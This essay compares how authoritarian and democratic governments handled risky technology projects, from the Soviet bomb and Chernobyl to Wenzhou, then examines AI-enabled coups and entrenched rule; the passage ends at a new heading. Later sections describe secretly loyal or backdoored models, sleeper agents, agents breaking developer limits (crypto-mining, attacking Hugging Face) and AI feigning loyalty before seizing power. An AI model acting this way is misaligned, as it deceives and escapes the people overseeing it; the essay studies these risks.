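Authoritarian leaders who ran large technology projects often depended on experts whose work they could not check. The Soviet Union built an atomic bomb in four years, but it also persecuted geneticists and ran nuclear reactors with a fault that their designers knew about. China has built the world's largest high-speed rail network and lost billions of yuan on failed chip factories.

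Famous cases are unrepresentative because historians write about triumphs and disasters much more than about ordinary projects that worked fairly well. Secrecy distorts the record further, because we know only about the failures a government admitted or could not hide. The Soviet government did not admit until 1989 that a tank of nuclear waste had exploded in 1957. Counting disasters under each kind of government would therefore prove little. The cases are more useful for learning who knew about a danger and what they were able to do about it.

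### The Soviet atomic bomb

In May 1945 the Soviet bomb project was so small that its leaders asked for only another 400 people. Two weeks after the United States bombed Hiroshima that August, Stalin made it the country's first priority. By 1951 the project involved more than 600,000 people, according to the historian in *David Holloway's Interview* (Atomic Heritage Foundation, 2018). Kirkus Reviews' summary of Holloway's book mentions hundreds of thousands of prisoners forced to work in the uranium mines and elsewhere. The scientists had originally promised a bomb in 1947, but they tested one in August 1949.

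Lavrentiy Beria, Stalin's secret police chief, supervised the Soviet atomic bomb project, though he did not understand physics or trust the physicists. When a scientist showed him some plutonium, Beria asked how he could know what it was. The scientist told him to feel its warmth, and Beria objected that somebody could have heated it. But he had better ways to check the scientists' work. Spies had supplied the design of a US bomb, which the Soviet scientists copied. After their first test, Beria asked a physicist who had watched a US test in 1946 whether the two explosions looked alike. Above all, everyone present at the test could see whether the bomb had exploded.

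The people running Mayak, the plant in the Urals that made the plutonium, also knew a good deal about the danger to their workers, because they measured radiation doses from the start. *Mortality of populations potentially exposed to ionising radiation, 1953–2010* reports that average yearly doses were around 200 milligrays or higher until 1953, about four times the current US legal limit for radiation workers. The plant kept running because Stalin wanted plutonium quickly.

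Mayak also poured radioactive waste into the Techa, a small river that villagers used for drinking and cooking. About 28,000 people lived along it. *Overview of Dose Assessment Developments and the Health of Riverside Residents* (Standring, Dowdall and Strand, 2009) reports that Mayak released 98% of this radioactivity between December 1949 and November 1951. The authorities began to restrict use of the water in 1951 and later moved about 7,500 people away, but by then the villagers had received most of their dose. After the waste tank exploded in 1957, the authorities evacuated another 10,200 people.

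### Plutonium at Hanford

The United States also harmed people by making plutonium, at Hanford in Washington State. Between 1944 and 1957, the site released more than 700,000 curies of radioactive iodine into the air, and people took it in mainly through milk. In December 1949, its operators deliberately released about 8,000 curies in one night without warning people living downwind, in an experiment meant to help detect Soviet plutonium plants. The public found out in 1986, when the government released 19,000 pages of records under pressure from journalists and campaigners. The US government had kept the experiment secret for 37 years, five years longer than the Soviet government denied the 1957 explosion.

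Mayak was still considerably more dangerous than Hanford. *Correction of confidence intervals in excess relative risk models* reports that Mayak's workers received substantially larger radiation doses than Hanford's, and attributes this to inadequate knowledge of radioactive materials. Ignorance can't be the whole explanation, because Mayak's managers had the dose measurements. Mayak at first put its most radioactive waste in the Techa River, while Hanford stored such waste in tanks, dozens of which later leaked. Geography also helped Hanford, because the Columbia River carries far more water than the Techa and so dilutes pollution more.

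The comparison suggests that military urgency and secrecy can lead a democracy to endanger its citizens and lie to them. Authoritarian rule probably made the harm worse, but two sites are not enough to show by how much. After 1986, Hanford's neighbours could sue and Congress could pay for health studies, but people had already been exposed by then.

### Why Stalin spared physics and not genetics

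Soviet ideologists attacked modern physics as well as biology. They called relativity and quantum mechanics "idealistic", which meant incompatible with Marxism. But both theories were essential to the bomb, and Vizgin (1999) argues in *The nuclear shield in the 'thirty-year war' of physicists against ignorant criticism* that physicists used the bomb project to protect their science. The project also protected individuals. When a party group investigated Lev Altshuler, a weapons physicist who had openly defended genetics, the bomb's chief designer told Beria that he needed Altshuler, and Beria left him alone.

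Geneticists had no such protection from Trofim Lysenko, a young agronomist whom Borinskaya, Ermolaev and Kolchinsky (2019) describe in *Lysenkoism Against Genetics*. Stalin's seizure of farms and grain had caused a food crisis, and his officials wanted quick results. Lysenko claimed that farmers could greatly increase yields by chilling the seeds of winter crops and sowing them in spring. In 1929 several leading scientists called the method promising but advised thorough testing first. The government ordered farms to adopt it in 1931. Geneticists said they needed four or five years to breed new varieties, but Lysenko promised to do it in two or three.

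By 1935 it was clear that the method took too much labour and could stop seeds from germinating. Lysenko blamed enemies, an explanation that appealed to Stalin. Between 1936 and 1938 the authorities shot 12 of the 52 members of the national agricultural academy on false charges. In 1940 they arrested Nikolai Vavilov, the country's leading plant geneticist, who starved to death in prison. Lysenko later promised Stalin 15,000 kilograms of wheat per hectare, when ordinary fields produced 700 to 800. In August 1948 Lysenko, with Stalin's approval, had genetics condemned as a false science. Geneticists could not work freely again until after 1964.

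Better reporting would not have solved this problem, because the Soviet leadership had already heard the objections to Lysenko. After the Second World War, biologists sent the party's Central Committee many letters about him. Stalin preferred Lysenko's theory because it matched his own beliefs about heredity and because he needed someone to blame for hunger. Lysenko could also attribute a bad harvest to many other causes, while a physicist had no such excuse if a bomb failed to explode.

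### Chernobyl

The Ministry of Medium Machine Building, a deliberately vague name for the ministry that took over the bomb programme, later supplied the design of Chernobyl's RBMK reactors. These used graphite to sustain the chain reaction and water to carry away heat. Water also absorbs some of the neutrons that keep the reaction going, and steam absorbs far fewer. Under some conditions, boiling therefore increased the reactor's power, which caused more boiling.

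Operators slowed the reaction by lowering rods of neutron-absorbing material into the core. Each main rod had a length of graphite attached below it, and when the rod was fully raised, 1.25 metres of water lay beneath the graphite. As the rod came down, the graphite pushed this water out. Graphite absorbs fewer neutrons than water, so the power at the bottom of the core briefly rose. An emergency shutdown could therefore speed up the reaction at first, and the rods took 18 seconds to go all the way in.

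Engineers discovered this effect in late 1983, while starting up two new reactors. One was the fourth reactor at Chernobyl, which exploded on 26 April 1986. The International Atomic Energy Agency's *The Chernobyl Accident* (1992) reports that the chief designer told the other plants about the problem and promised to correct it. He did not change the rods, and nobody imposed the limits he had proposed on how far operators could raise them. People apparently thought the dangerous conditions would never occur.

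The plants heard about the rods, but their operating instructions did not change, so the common claim that officials hid the reactor's faults from its operators is only partly true. Officials were less open about a 1975 accident at an RBMK near Leningrad. They blamed it on a badly made fuel channel, although experts who studied it understood that the reactor's design was responsible. The people in charge of running other RBMKs never learned the real causes. The operators at Chernobyl knew they had to keep a minimum number of rods in use, but they thought this was only to spread power evenly. They did not know that having too few could make the reactor unstable.

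During a test at Chernobyl that night, the operators let the power fall well below the planned level, changed the procedure on the spot and raised nearly all the control rods. The shutdown that followed may have caused the final power surge, though the IAEA thinks nobody may ever know for certain. About 30 people died within months. *Top Secret Chernobyl* (Savranskaya, 2020) cites a UN study that projected 4,000 deaths among clean-up workers and evacuees, but other estimates are much higher.

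The Politburo, the party's highest body, discussed the disaster on 3 July. According to *Chernyaev's Notes from the Politburo Session About Chernobyl* (1986), a member asked the energy official Gennady Shasharin whether he had known that the reactor was unreliable. Shasharin said yes, but "you will not find it in the papers". The chemist Valery Legasov said that the reactor's weak spot had been known for 15 years, according to the National Security Archive's *CC CPSU Politburo Session, July 3, 1986* (1986).

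Mikhail Gorbachev, the Soviet leader, told the meeting that the party could have prevented the Chernobyl accident if it had received correct information in time. That is doubtful, because in 1979 the KGB, the Soviet security service, had warned the Central Committee about construction defects at the plant, and the committee filed the report away, according to Seventeen Moments in Soviet History's *KGB Report on Construction Flaws at Chernobyl* (1979). Those defects did not cause the explosion, but the episode shows a warning could reach the party's leaders and still have no effect.

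Gorbachev also said that the world should hear the full truth. Yet when Soviet experts presented the accident to the IAEA in Vienna that August, they put nearly all the blame on the operators and did not mention the fault in the rods, which they acknowledged a year later. Officials announced the main technical changes much sooner, less than a month and a half after the explosion. Engineers had proposed many of these changes years before. The Soviet nuclear industry later installed redesigned rods and a second shutdown system that worked in 2.5 seconds.

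### The Challenger disaster

Three months before Chernobyl exploded, the US space shuttle Challenger broke apart soon after launch, killing all seven people aboard. Rubber rings that sealed the joints of its booster rockets had failed in the cold. Engineers had seen damage to such rings since 1981. The night before the launch, engineers at Morton Thiokol, which made the boosters, advised against flying in such cold. NASA, the US space agency, had planned 15 flights that year, and its managers challenged the advice. Thiokol's managers then overruled their own engineers, and the officials who made the final launch decision never heard about the dispute.

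Free elections and a free press did not prevent the Challenger disaster. As at Chernobyl, specialists knew about the fault, and managers believed the system was safe because it had survived before. But the aftermath was very different. Within about four months, a presidential commission had questioned witnesses on television and published a detailed account of the decision to launch. When Thiokol demoted an engineer who had testified, members of Congress intervened, and the company put him in charge of redesigning the joint that had failed. NASA did not fly another shuttle for 32 months. It still lost a second shuttle in 2003, and investigators found that managers had again grown used to a known fault.

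### China's chip funds and the Wuhan factory

China's chip programme also failed, but it mainly harmed public finances rather than safety. Hongxin (HSMC), a new company, began planning a factory in Wuhan in 2017, when China wanted to depend less on imported chips. Caixin's *Idle Cranes, Unfinished Buildings Are All That's Left in China's Former Field* (2021) puts the planned investment at 128 billion yuan ($19.8 billion). Local officials quickly backed the project, and the company hired a famous Taiwanese engineer to run it.

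In July 2020 the district government warned in a public report that the project might run out of money. The city took it over, and it closed in June 2021 without producing any chips commercially. Fortune (2024) blames malpractice and fraud for the funding gap. The project was one of several such failures. A city could announce a factory years before anyone could tell whether it would work, and The China Project's *Wuhan Semiconductor stalls amid China's push to develop domestic chipmakers* links the failures to local governments that were eager for subsidies but unprepared to follow through.

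In 2022 investigators began arresting executives of the central government's main chip investment fund, known as the Big Fund, and the heads of companies it had supported. One of those company heads was Zhao Weiguo, the former chairman of Tsinghua Unigroup, which had built up more than 200 billion yuan of debt before it defaulted in 2020, according to Bamboo Works' *Zhao Weiguo gets suspended death sentence*. In May 2025 a court gave Zhao a death sentence with a two-year reprieve, as Caixin reported in *China Sentences Former Chip Magnate to Death With Reprieve for Corruption* (2025). Li (2025), in *China Hands Suspended Death Sentence to Chipmaker Unigroup's Former Boss*, puts the state's losses from his crimes at about 1.4 billion yuan.

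That is less than 1% of Unigroup's debt, so bad investments probably cost far more than theft. Prosecutors can punish a bribe much more easily than a foolish investment that the leadership encouraged. The government kept the policy, and in 2024 it created a third Big Fund, its largest yet. One of the policy's successes is Yangtze Memory, another Wuhan company, which received money from both the Big Fund and Unigroup and became a serious competitor in memory chips.

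### The first reports of COVID-19

Wuhan was also where China's system for reporting new diseases failed. To stop local officials from concealing epidemics, as they had with SARS in 2002 and 2003, Beijing had built a computer network that let hospitals report infections directly to national experts.

In late December 2019, Wuhan doctors saw patients with an unfamiliar pneumonia and told their hospitals. Local health officials wanted to approve reports before hospitals entered them in the disease-reporting network, so the network issued no alert. Experts in Beijing reportedly learned of the cases on 30 December from leaked notices online. The next day the city announced 27 cases and said it had found no clear evidence that the disease spread between people. In January, while local politicians held their annual meetings, the city reported no new cases for more than a week.

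National officials, like local ones, withheld information. On 14 January the head of the National Health Commission privately told provincial officials that the outbreak was the most serious challenge since SARS and that the disease might be spreading between people. The government did not publicly confirm this spread until 20 January, and it locked down Wuhan three days later. Shengjie Lai and colleagues later estimated that acting one week earlier would have led to 66% fewer cases in China by the end of February, and acting three weeks earlier to 95% fewer. These estimates come from a model, but they show how much harm a short delay can do when a danger grows exponentially.

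After officials hid the outbreak in Wuhan, the party replaced the top officials in the city and its province, and the police withdrew their reprimand of Li Wenliang, the doctor who had warned his colleagues. But people who exposed the outbreak without permission could still go to prison. Zhang Zhan had filmed it as an independent reporter, and in December 2020 a court sentenced her to four years.

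### High-speed rail before and after Wenzhou

China's high-speed railway was a prestige project, and Liu Zhijun, the railways minister, expanded it very quickly. The government dismissed him in February 2011 over corruption. On 23 July, lightning disabled a train near the city of Wenzhou, and faulty signalling let another train run into it, killing 40 people.

After a bullet train crash in China, railway officials began burying wreckage at the site, which led to public accusations of a cover-up. The official inquiry later said the officials were following past practice and had stopped before burying vital evidence. Thousands of people criticised the ministry on social media, and even state media were unusually sceptical, according to Claims Journal's *China Blames 54 Officials for Bullet Train Crash* (2011). Censors soon told newspapers to limit their coverage, and the government missed its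 own deadline for publishing the findings.

The inquiry's December report nevertheless found serious design flaws in the signalling equipment and lax safety controls, and it blamed 54 people. Beijing Review (2011) names Liu and the former chairman of the company that made the equipment among those mainly responsible. The government had lowered train speeds in August, and the ministry recalled the flawed equipment and modified the controls on three lines, as Xin (2011) reports in *Wenzhou train crash 'due to design failures'*. It also planned to cut railway investment by 15% the following year.

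In 2013 the government abolished the railways ministry, which had both run the trains and regulated their safety, and gave the two jobs to separate bodies. Over the decade after the crash, the high-speed network grew more than fourfold without another collision that killed passengers. An authoritarian state can therefore learn from a disaster and keep the improvements.

Conditions favoured admitting the railway's faults. Officials could not hide a crash on a viaduct, and many passengers were prosperous city residents whose opinion the party cares about. China also hoped to sell its trains abroad. The new minister could admit to serious faults fairly safely because Liu had made most of the decisions.

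### What the cases have in common

The table compares the pressure for results in each case with how soon leaders could see that something had gone wrong.

| Case | Who wanted the result | Pressure for speed | When leaders could see a failure |
|---|---|---|---|
| Soviet bomb | Stalin | A bomb promised for 1947 | Immediately, at the test |
| Waste at Mayak and Hanford | The same governments that wanted the bombs | The arms race | Often years later, through illness |
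| Lysenko's crops | Stalin and his officials | New varieties in two to three years | After several harvests, which could also fail for other reasons |
| Chernobyl | Soviet ministries | Targets for electricity | When a rare set of conditions arose |
| Challenger | NASA | 15 flights planned for 1986 | Immediately, on television |
| Wuhan chip factory | Local governments | The campaign to replace imported chips | After about three years without a chip |
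| First COVID-19 cases | No customer | Annual political meetings | After weeks of hidden spread |
| Wenzhou | Railways ministry | Rapid expansion | Immediately, in public |

Leaders got what they asked for most reliably when they could see the result themselves. Safety suffered when harm appeared late, rarely or far away. Secrecy made this worse under both authoritarian and democratic governments, because it kept people at one site from learning about failures at another.

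Suppose a manager has a month left before a deadline. If his team works on performance, the chance of meeting the deadline rises from 60% to 80%. If it works on safety, the chance of a serious accident one day falls from 10% to 2%, but investigators would trace only one accident in five back to him. Safety work then lowers his risk of being punished for an accident by 1.6 percentage points, while performance work lowers his risk of missing the deadline by 20. He will choose safety only if he expects the punishment for an accident to be more than 12.5 times as severe as the punishment for a missed deadline. If investigators traced every accident back to him, that threshold would fall to 2.5 times.

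Frontier AI also combines visible results with hidden dangers. A government can quickly learn whether a model writes good code or finds flaws in a rival's software, but it is much harder to learn whether the model would resist correction in an untested situation. The RBMK's control rods likewise worked normally until an unusual combination of conditions arose. A ruler who needs powerful AI may protect its engineers from ideologues, as Stalin protected his physicists, and still largely ignore dangers that don't delay the result.

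Having a single customer is less of a problem in Chinese AI today. The Ministry of Medium Machine Building answered to one government and could keep its faults secret, while DeepSeek and Moonshot have customers and competitors, and publish models that foreigners can test. Much of that outside scrutiny would disappear if Beijing moved its most advanced work into a secret military programme, as it would if Washington did the same. Leaders' deadlines have also mattered less so far, because the "AI Plus" programme sets targets for how widely people use AI rather than for when a company must finish a more powerful model, though competition between companies can create similar pressure.

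Chinese scientists can currently publish evidence that models deceive their testers or escape from test environments. Lysenko's career suggests that this could become politically risky if Xi personally endorsed the view that AI is only a tool and can never pursue goals of its own. That danger is harder to see in advance. There is no sign that he has endorsed this view, and his public warnings about keeping AI under human control make it less likely that he will.

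Soviet engineers repaired the RBMK reactors after Chernobyl, and China improved its railways after the Wenzhou train crash. Both governments were still in control after the disaster and had time to find and correct the fault. A serious loss of control over AI might not leave a government that chance, so the most useful evidence would come from smaller incidents, such as the Alibaba agent that began mining cryptocurrency during training. Soviet officials had similar warnings from the Leningrad accident of 1975 and the control rod tests of 1983, but they left the reactors largely unchanged until the explosion at Chernobyl.

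## What changes when rulers no longer need people's cooperation

Stalin protected his physicists because he could not build a bomb without them. Every ruler similarly depends on soldiers and police to enforce his orders, officials to collect taxes and run services, and workers to produce the wealth he taxes. *Gradual Disempowerment* (2025), a paper on how people could lose influence as AI takes over their work, argues that states serve human needs largely because they depend on human participation. It notes that even totalitarian states need people to staff their security services. A ruler who could get the same work from machines would have less reason to care what these people thought.

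### What soldiers, officials and workers can refuse

Tunisia's president, Zine el-Abidine Ben Ali, fled the country in January 2011 after weeks of protests. *The Rising Threat of Revolt in Autocracies* (Kendall-Taylor and Frantz) cites scholars who think the Tunisian and Egyptian armies resisted calls for a brutal crackdown because they were professional. Syria's largely clan-based security services fought for the regime. According to *New Data Set* (Geddes, Wright and Frantz, 2014), officers and civilians who had supported Ben Ali then helped move Tunisia towards democracy. A later president dismantled much of that democracy from 2021.

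One commander's refusal is rarely enough to stop a crackdown. In May 1989 Major General Xu Qinxian refused to lead the 38th Group Army into Beijing against the protesters in Tiananmen Square. Other commanders obeyed, and a military court sent Xu to prison for five years.

Secret plans fail more easily than open orders because a single leak can ruin them. If each person in a plot has a 5% chance of exposing it, a plot that needs ten people has a 60% chance of staying secret, but the chance falls to 0.6% if it needs 100.

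Officials usually resist more quietly, by delaying, leaking or doing a job badly. Nagawa (2026), in *Will AI Surveillance End Bureaucratic Autonomy?*, argues that this helps restrain abuses of power and works because politicians cannot fully observe what officials think or do. AI can now combine records from many separate systems and show who is deliberately delaying.

A ruler's dependence on officials doesn't always help the public, because officials also use the power it gives them to protect themselves. A Chinese system called Zero Trust compared more than 150 government databases and flagged 8,700 officials for embezzlement and nepotism. Local governments began to withdraw it in 2019 under pressure from the officials it monitored, according to *Dictators Want to Automate Their Henchmen. Good Luck!* (Gunitsky, 2026).

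Workers can cut off a ruler's income by striking. Strikes by Iranian oil workers stopped most of the country's oil exports in late 1978, and the Shah left Iran the following January. Rulers who depend on workers also have a reason to invest in them. *Gradual Disempowerment* describes universal schooling as partly a response to the state's need for its citizens.

### The argument about AI-enabled coups

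*AI-Enabled Coups* (2025), a report by the research organisation Forethought, examines how a small group, or even one person, could use advanced AI to seize a country with little human help. It assumes AI that surpasses top human experts at designing weapons, planning and hacking, and robots that can fully replace soldiers, neither of which any army has yet.

The simplest danger in the report is AI that openly obeys one leader. If he is the legal commander of the armed forces, he has a respectable reason to demand obedience. In one of Forethought's scenarios, an army facing a foreign threat hurriedly buys robot soldiers trained to follow both the law and the head of state. Nobody has decided which takes priority when the two conflict, so the robots sometimes carry out illegal orders that human soldiers might have refused.

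An AI system could also be secretly loyal to someone. The head of an AI company might tell the models that do its research to build a hidden loyalty into the next generation of models. Each generation would then pass the loyalty on to the next, and an army could eventually buy a model that had it. Researchers have already made "sleeper agents", models that hide a goal until they can act on it. In 2025 Forethought judged such deception basic and easy to discover, but expected it to become harder to find, especially for auditors whose own AI was weaker than the developer's.

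Even without robot soldiers, a few people could gain power by keeping the most capable models to themselves. Rising costs may leave only one or two leading developers, or a government may merge competing developers for security reasons. Many of the developers' employees can use the best models today because their work requires it, but once AI does that work, perhaps only a few executives or officials will have access. They would have far better advice on strategy, persuasion and hacking than anyone who wanted to stop them.

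Controlling part of an army may be enough to seize power. Forethought points out that coups have succeeded with only a few battalions when the plotters could keep other forces from intervening. More than 200 coups succeeded between 1950 and 2010, so AI would add to an existing danger.

Forethought recommends that democracies train military AI to follow the law, buy it from several suppliers, and make sure no one person can command enough of it to take over. In a state where the ruler can change the law or ignore the courts, an AI that follows the law protects the public much less.

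### Rulers who are already in power

An authoritarian ruler can use obedient machines to gradually replace the people who might remove him, without staging a coup. In October 2025 the Chinese Communist Party expelled nine senior officers, including He Weidong, a vice-chairman of the commission that commands the armed forces. The official reason was corruption, but a leader who has to keep removing generals would probably value forces that needed fewer generals.

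Some governments have said they want to replace officials with AI. Gunitsky reports that Russia's digital development minister said in 2025 that AI could replace half of the country's officials. In 2026 the prime minister of the United Arab Emirates announced that AI agents would take over half of federal government operations within two years. These are still ambitions, and both governments may mainly want to save money.

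AI presenters let state broadcasters rely less on employees who might protest on air. *The AI Autocrat* (Gunitsky and Schneier, 2026) describes how Marina Ovsyannikova, an editor at a Russian state channel, ran onto the set of the evening news in March 2022 with a sign against the war in Ukraine. Margarita Simonyan, the head of the Russian network RT, has since said that some of its presenters are AI-generated. She was pleased that they need no salary and that nobody will arrest them.

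In selectorate theory, a ruler provides fewer public goods when he needs fewer supporters. With the invented numbers used earlier, reducing the supporters he needs from 100 to ten would cut spending on the public good from 9% to 1% of his total. The remaining supporters might not benefit for long. Forethought warns that after a coup, the new ruler could replace even his closest allies with AI.

The ruler's interest in a productive population could shrink too. If a government takes 30% of national output in tax and each dollar spent on schools and clinics raises output by $4, it gets back $1.20 per dollar, so the spending pays for itself. If AI did most of the work and the same dollar raised output by only $1, the government would get back 30 cents. Forethought compares this with the "resource curse", in which governments that live on oil or minerals become less accountable because they depend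 less on taxing their citizens.

However, the ruler must first survive a period when he still needs the people he is replacing. Officers who expect to lose their troops to machines have a reason to move against him while they still command those troops. The officials who defeated Zero Trust were resisting only monitoring, and they would have more reason to resist dismissal. A careful ruler might therefore first replace people who cannot retaliate, such as newsreaders, and replace the army last.

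### How dictatorships have ended

Authoritarian regimes often survive the fall of a dictator. Geddes and colleagues studied 280 authoritarian regimes between 1946 and 2010 and found that only about 45% of leadership changes brought a change of regime. More than half of the regimes that fell were followed by another authoritarian one, as when clerical rule replaced Iran's monarchy.

The table lists five ways in which authoritarian rule has ended, and what highly capable, obedient AI might change.

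| How it ended | Example | How AI could protect the regime | What could still threaten it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Defeat in war | Nazi Germany, 1945 | A large lead in military AI | A rival with equal or better AI |
| Outside intervention | Iraq, 2003 | Automated defences that make invasion costly | Foreign control over chips or models |
| Uprising | Tunisia, 2011 | Forces that do not refuse to attack crowds | Sabotage, or people using AI to organise |
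| Elite revolt | Portugal, 1974 | Fewer officers with troops to command | The people who control the AI |
| Failed succession | Spain after Franco's death in 1975 | An AI that keeps enforcing the dead ruler's policies | Heirs who fight over the AI |

AI would probably do most to prevent uprisings and elite revolts, since both depend on people refusing to cooperate. *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* (2025) describes a dictator who uses a totally loyal army and police force of drones and robots to suppress uprisings. That would matter a great deal for democracy, because Kendall-Taylor and Frantz found that democracy followed 45% of the revolts that removed an authoritarian leader between 1950 and 2012, but only 10% of successful coups. Countries where revolts succeeded may have been readier for democracy anyway, but democracy followed no other kind of departure from office as often.

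Revolts had also been growing more important. Among authoritarian leaders who lost office, the share who left during a revolt rose from 4% to 12% after the Cold War. Military coups removed almost half of those who lost office in the 1960s and 1970s, but fewer than 10% in the decade to 2012.

AI could prevent defeat or foreign intervention only if the regime kept up with its enemies in AI. China's models are several months behind the best US ones, so its leaders cannot count on AI to protect them from foreign threats. A smaller state that bought its AI from a great power might even be easier for outsiders to overthrow.

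Authoritarian regimes usually survive a leader's death in office. Erica Frantz and Andrea Kendall-Taylor examined all 79 cases of dictators who died in office between 1946 and 2012, and in 87% of them the regime was still intact through the following year (*When dictators die, stability reigns*, 2016). According to Good Authority, coups occurred in 6% of the years in which a leader died in office and in 32% of those in which one left by other means, though those other means include coups. Even among personal regimes, about 80% survive the leader's death (Meduza's *A very grim portrait*, 2023).

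A regime can outlast its leader and still change. China's Communist Party stayed in power after Mao Zedong died in 1976, and within a few years it had abandoned much of his economic policy and greatly reduced political terror. An AI that kept enforcing a dead ruler's wishes could prevent this kind of reform as well as the regime's collapse.

### Whether authoritarian rule could become permanent

*Stable totalitarianism*, an article from the career advice organisation 80,000 Hours, considers whether a totalitarian regime could last for thousands of years. It argues that war, resistance and succession have always stopped such regimes before, and that AI might overcome all three. A ruler could direct an AI to keep pursuing his goals after his death, and use error correction (checking copies of data against one another) to keep those goals from changing. The article also describes a less extreme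 outcome, in which one large country comes under indefinite authoritarian control while the rest of the world continues to change.

There are no past cases from which to calculate the probability of permanent rule. 80,000 Hours puts the chance of stable totalitarianism below 1% but calls its calculation highly simplified. *David Althaus's Shortform* cites an estimate of about a 1 in 30,000 chance that a totalitarian regime will control the world indefinitely. Althaus thinks it considerably more likely that one will control a significant part of humanity's future.

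The estimates are so sensitive because they multiply the chances of several unlikely events. 80,000 Hours divides the process into three steps: a totalitarian regime must exist, dominate much of the world and entrench itself. The chance of all three happening would be about 1 in 37,000 if each step had a 3% chance, and about 1 in 37 if each had a 30% chance. Nobody has good enough evidence to choose between such figures, so they are best treated as speculation.

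Data on ordinary dictatorships are more solid but provide little evidence about whether a regime could be permanent. The typical dictatorship lasted about ten years between 1946 and 2000 and has lasted nearly 25 years since then, according to figures Democracy Digest quotes from Kendall-Taylor, Frantz and Joseph Wright, who link the increase to digital technology. Part of the increase probably comes from the decline of military regimes, which tend to be short-lived and which fell from 38% of autocracies between 1940 and 1990 to less than 10% by the 2010s.

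AI could help a regime last much longer without making it permanent. A regime with a 4% chance of falling each year survives for 25 years on average. If AI cut that risk to 1%, the average would rise to 100 years, longer than the Soviet Union existed, but the regime's chance of lasting 1,000 years would still be only about 0.004%. Permanent rule would require AI to remove almost every danger to the regime, including dangers from the AI itself. A regime that fell far short of that could still ruin the lives of several generations.

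### Engineers, chips and foreign suppliers

Gunitsky doubts that automation would free a ruler from dependence on others. Engineers have to build, maintain and retrain the systems, and the ruler cannot judge their work. Gunitsky and Schneier call these engineers "digital praetorians", after the guards who protected Roman emperors and sometimes replaced them. During a revolt, engineers could delay warnings or adjust what the ruler sees without anyone in the palace noticing.

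Russia already treats its engineers as hard to replace. When computer specialists began to leave after the invasion of Ukraine in February 2022, the government gave technology workers subsidised mortgages and deferments from conscription, and exempted their companies from taxes. It had to keep many workers happy because it could not know which of them it would need.

These benefits also show the limits of the reply, because they are private goods for a small group that the ruler needs, as selectorate theory predicts. Engineers could restrain a ruler who threatened them, but they would have much less reason than a conscript army to care about bread prices or a massacre in a distant province. Their power may also be temporary. Forethought expects AI eventually to replace the people who develop it, and Zhipu's plan for a self-training model supports that expectation.

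Most authoritarian states also depend on foreigners. OpenAI and the US software company Oracle will operate the large data centre in Abu Dhabi, so US law will govern the companies that run it. In June 2026 a US export-control order barred foreign nationals from using Anthropic's two most advanced models. Anthropic shut the models off for everyone until the government lifted the controls on 30 June. A ruler whose police relied on either model would have lost access to it during the shutdown.

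Gunitsky notes that rulers have often chosen foreign guards because foreigners have fewer ties to local rivals. In 2011 Abu Dhabi's crown prince paid half a billion dollars to the company of Erik Prince, a US security contractor, to build a battalion of foreign troops that could put down revolts. A foreign AI supplier might offer the same advantage, as long as its government stayed friendly to the ruler.

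When a supplier refuses work, a competitor may accept it. Toda Peace Institute's *When the guardrails come off* describes how Anthropic rejected Pentagon contract terms because they did too little to prevent mass surveillance of Americans and fully autonomous weapons. On 28 February 2026, President Trump ordered federal agencies to stop using Anthropic's technology. Within hours, OpenAI announced its own agreement to put models on classified military networks.

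Open-weight models further reduce suppliers' leverage, since a government can run them without the developer's permission. It would still need chips and electricity, and its models would usually be less capable than the best ones. China is less exposed to pressure from suppliers than the Gulf states are because it develops its own models, but it still depends partly on foreign chips.

### Whether AI forces would obey

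Rulers still need people to use force. *Authoritarian AI's Last-Mile Problem* (Lian, 2026) points out that surveillance does not enforce anything by itself, and that a regime's enforcers can shirk, defect or disobey. Iran's use of foreign militias against the uprising of January 2026 suggests that a ruler who doubts his own soldiers can find substitutes before robots are available.

If machines did replace human enforcers, the ruler would depend on their training to make them obey, even in situations that nobody had tested. Veitch argues that "machine loyalty" is no loyalty at all in human terms, but a machine doesn't need feelings to follow orders.

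Copies of one model would also fail together. If 1% of a ruler's 10,000 human guards are disloyal, he has 100 traitors and 9,900 people to stop them. If he relies on 10,000 copies of a model that has a 1% chance of being disloyal, there is a 99% chance that every copy is loyal and a 1% chance that all 10,000 are disloyal. He could reduce this danger by buying different models from several suppliers, much as dictators have long kept rival security forces, but he would then depend on more people.

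Someone else could also take over an automated army. *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* lists backdoors, instructions inserted by insiders and cyberattacks as ways to subvert one. Such attacks are especially attractive to a foreign enemy because a successful hacker may gain the use of a tank that a bomb would only destroy.

Evidence from 2025 and 2026 gives rulers good reason to worry. An Alibaba-linked agent mined cryptocurrency and OpenAI models attacked Hugging Face, in both cases breaking limits that their developers had set. Neither case involved an attempt to seize power, but breaking such limits is a serious fault in any system that controls weapons.

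A ruler who discovers such a fault may not be able to go back. *Superintelligence Strategy* (2025) argues that once armed forces rely on AI, removing it would endanger national security, so governments would effectively have to keep it. *Compute-Sovereignty Capture* (2026) describes how officials could keep the power to sign orders while the automated systems beneath them determined which policies were possible, in which case a ruler might still appear to be in charge.

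An AI that disobeys a ruler would not necessarily help his subjects. A soldier who refuses to fire on a crowd often does so because he sympathises with the people in it, but an AI that disobeys because of a flaw in its training might have goals as bad for the public as the ruler's. Forethought considers a coup in which the plotters use AI that only pretends to be loyal. They win at first, but the AI later takes power from them.

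### Whether a secure ruler would treat people better

Rulers' fear of losing power causes much of the violence in authoritarian states. The killings in Iran in January 2026 fit this view, since the regime used extreme violence when its survival was in doubt. A ruler whom nobody could overthrow might therefore have less reason to be brutal. He might also be more careful with AI, because he would not need to gamble on fast development to stay in power.

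Stalin's rule does not fit well with the argument that rulers repress less once they are secure. By 1937 he had defeated all his serious rivals in the party, yet over the next two years the secret police shot about 680,000 people. He may still have felt insecure, but that would also weaken the argument, because better protection does not always make a suspicious ruler feel safe.

The economist Mancur Olson gave another reason to expect decent treatment. He compared a secure ruler to a bandit who settles down and stops robbing people of everything, because he can take more from them over time if they prosper. This incentive depends on the ruler living off what his subjects produce. If AI produced most of his income, he would gain much less from their prosperity.

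The Gulf monarchies offer a partial test, since oil has long given them income that depends little on their citizens' work. They provide citizens with generous services and many public jobs, which counts against the most pessimistic predictions. But the migrant workers who make up much of the population get far less. Fear of unrest also explains some of the generosity. Saudi Arabia announced about $130 billion in new spending during the Arab uprisings in 2011, but robot police could remove the fear that prompts such spending.

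AI could make a ruler so rich that he could give the public more while spending a smaller share of his budget. A ruler who spends 30% of a $100 billion budget on the public provides $30 billion. If AI raised his budget to $2 trillion, he could provide twice as much by spending only 3%. Many people might then live better than they do today, but he or his heirs could stop the payments without risking their power.

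## Whether democracies and private companies have better incentives

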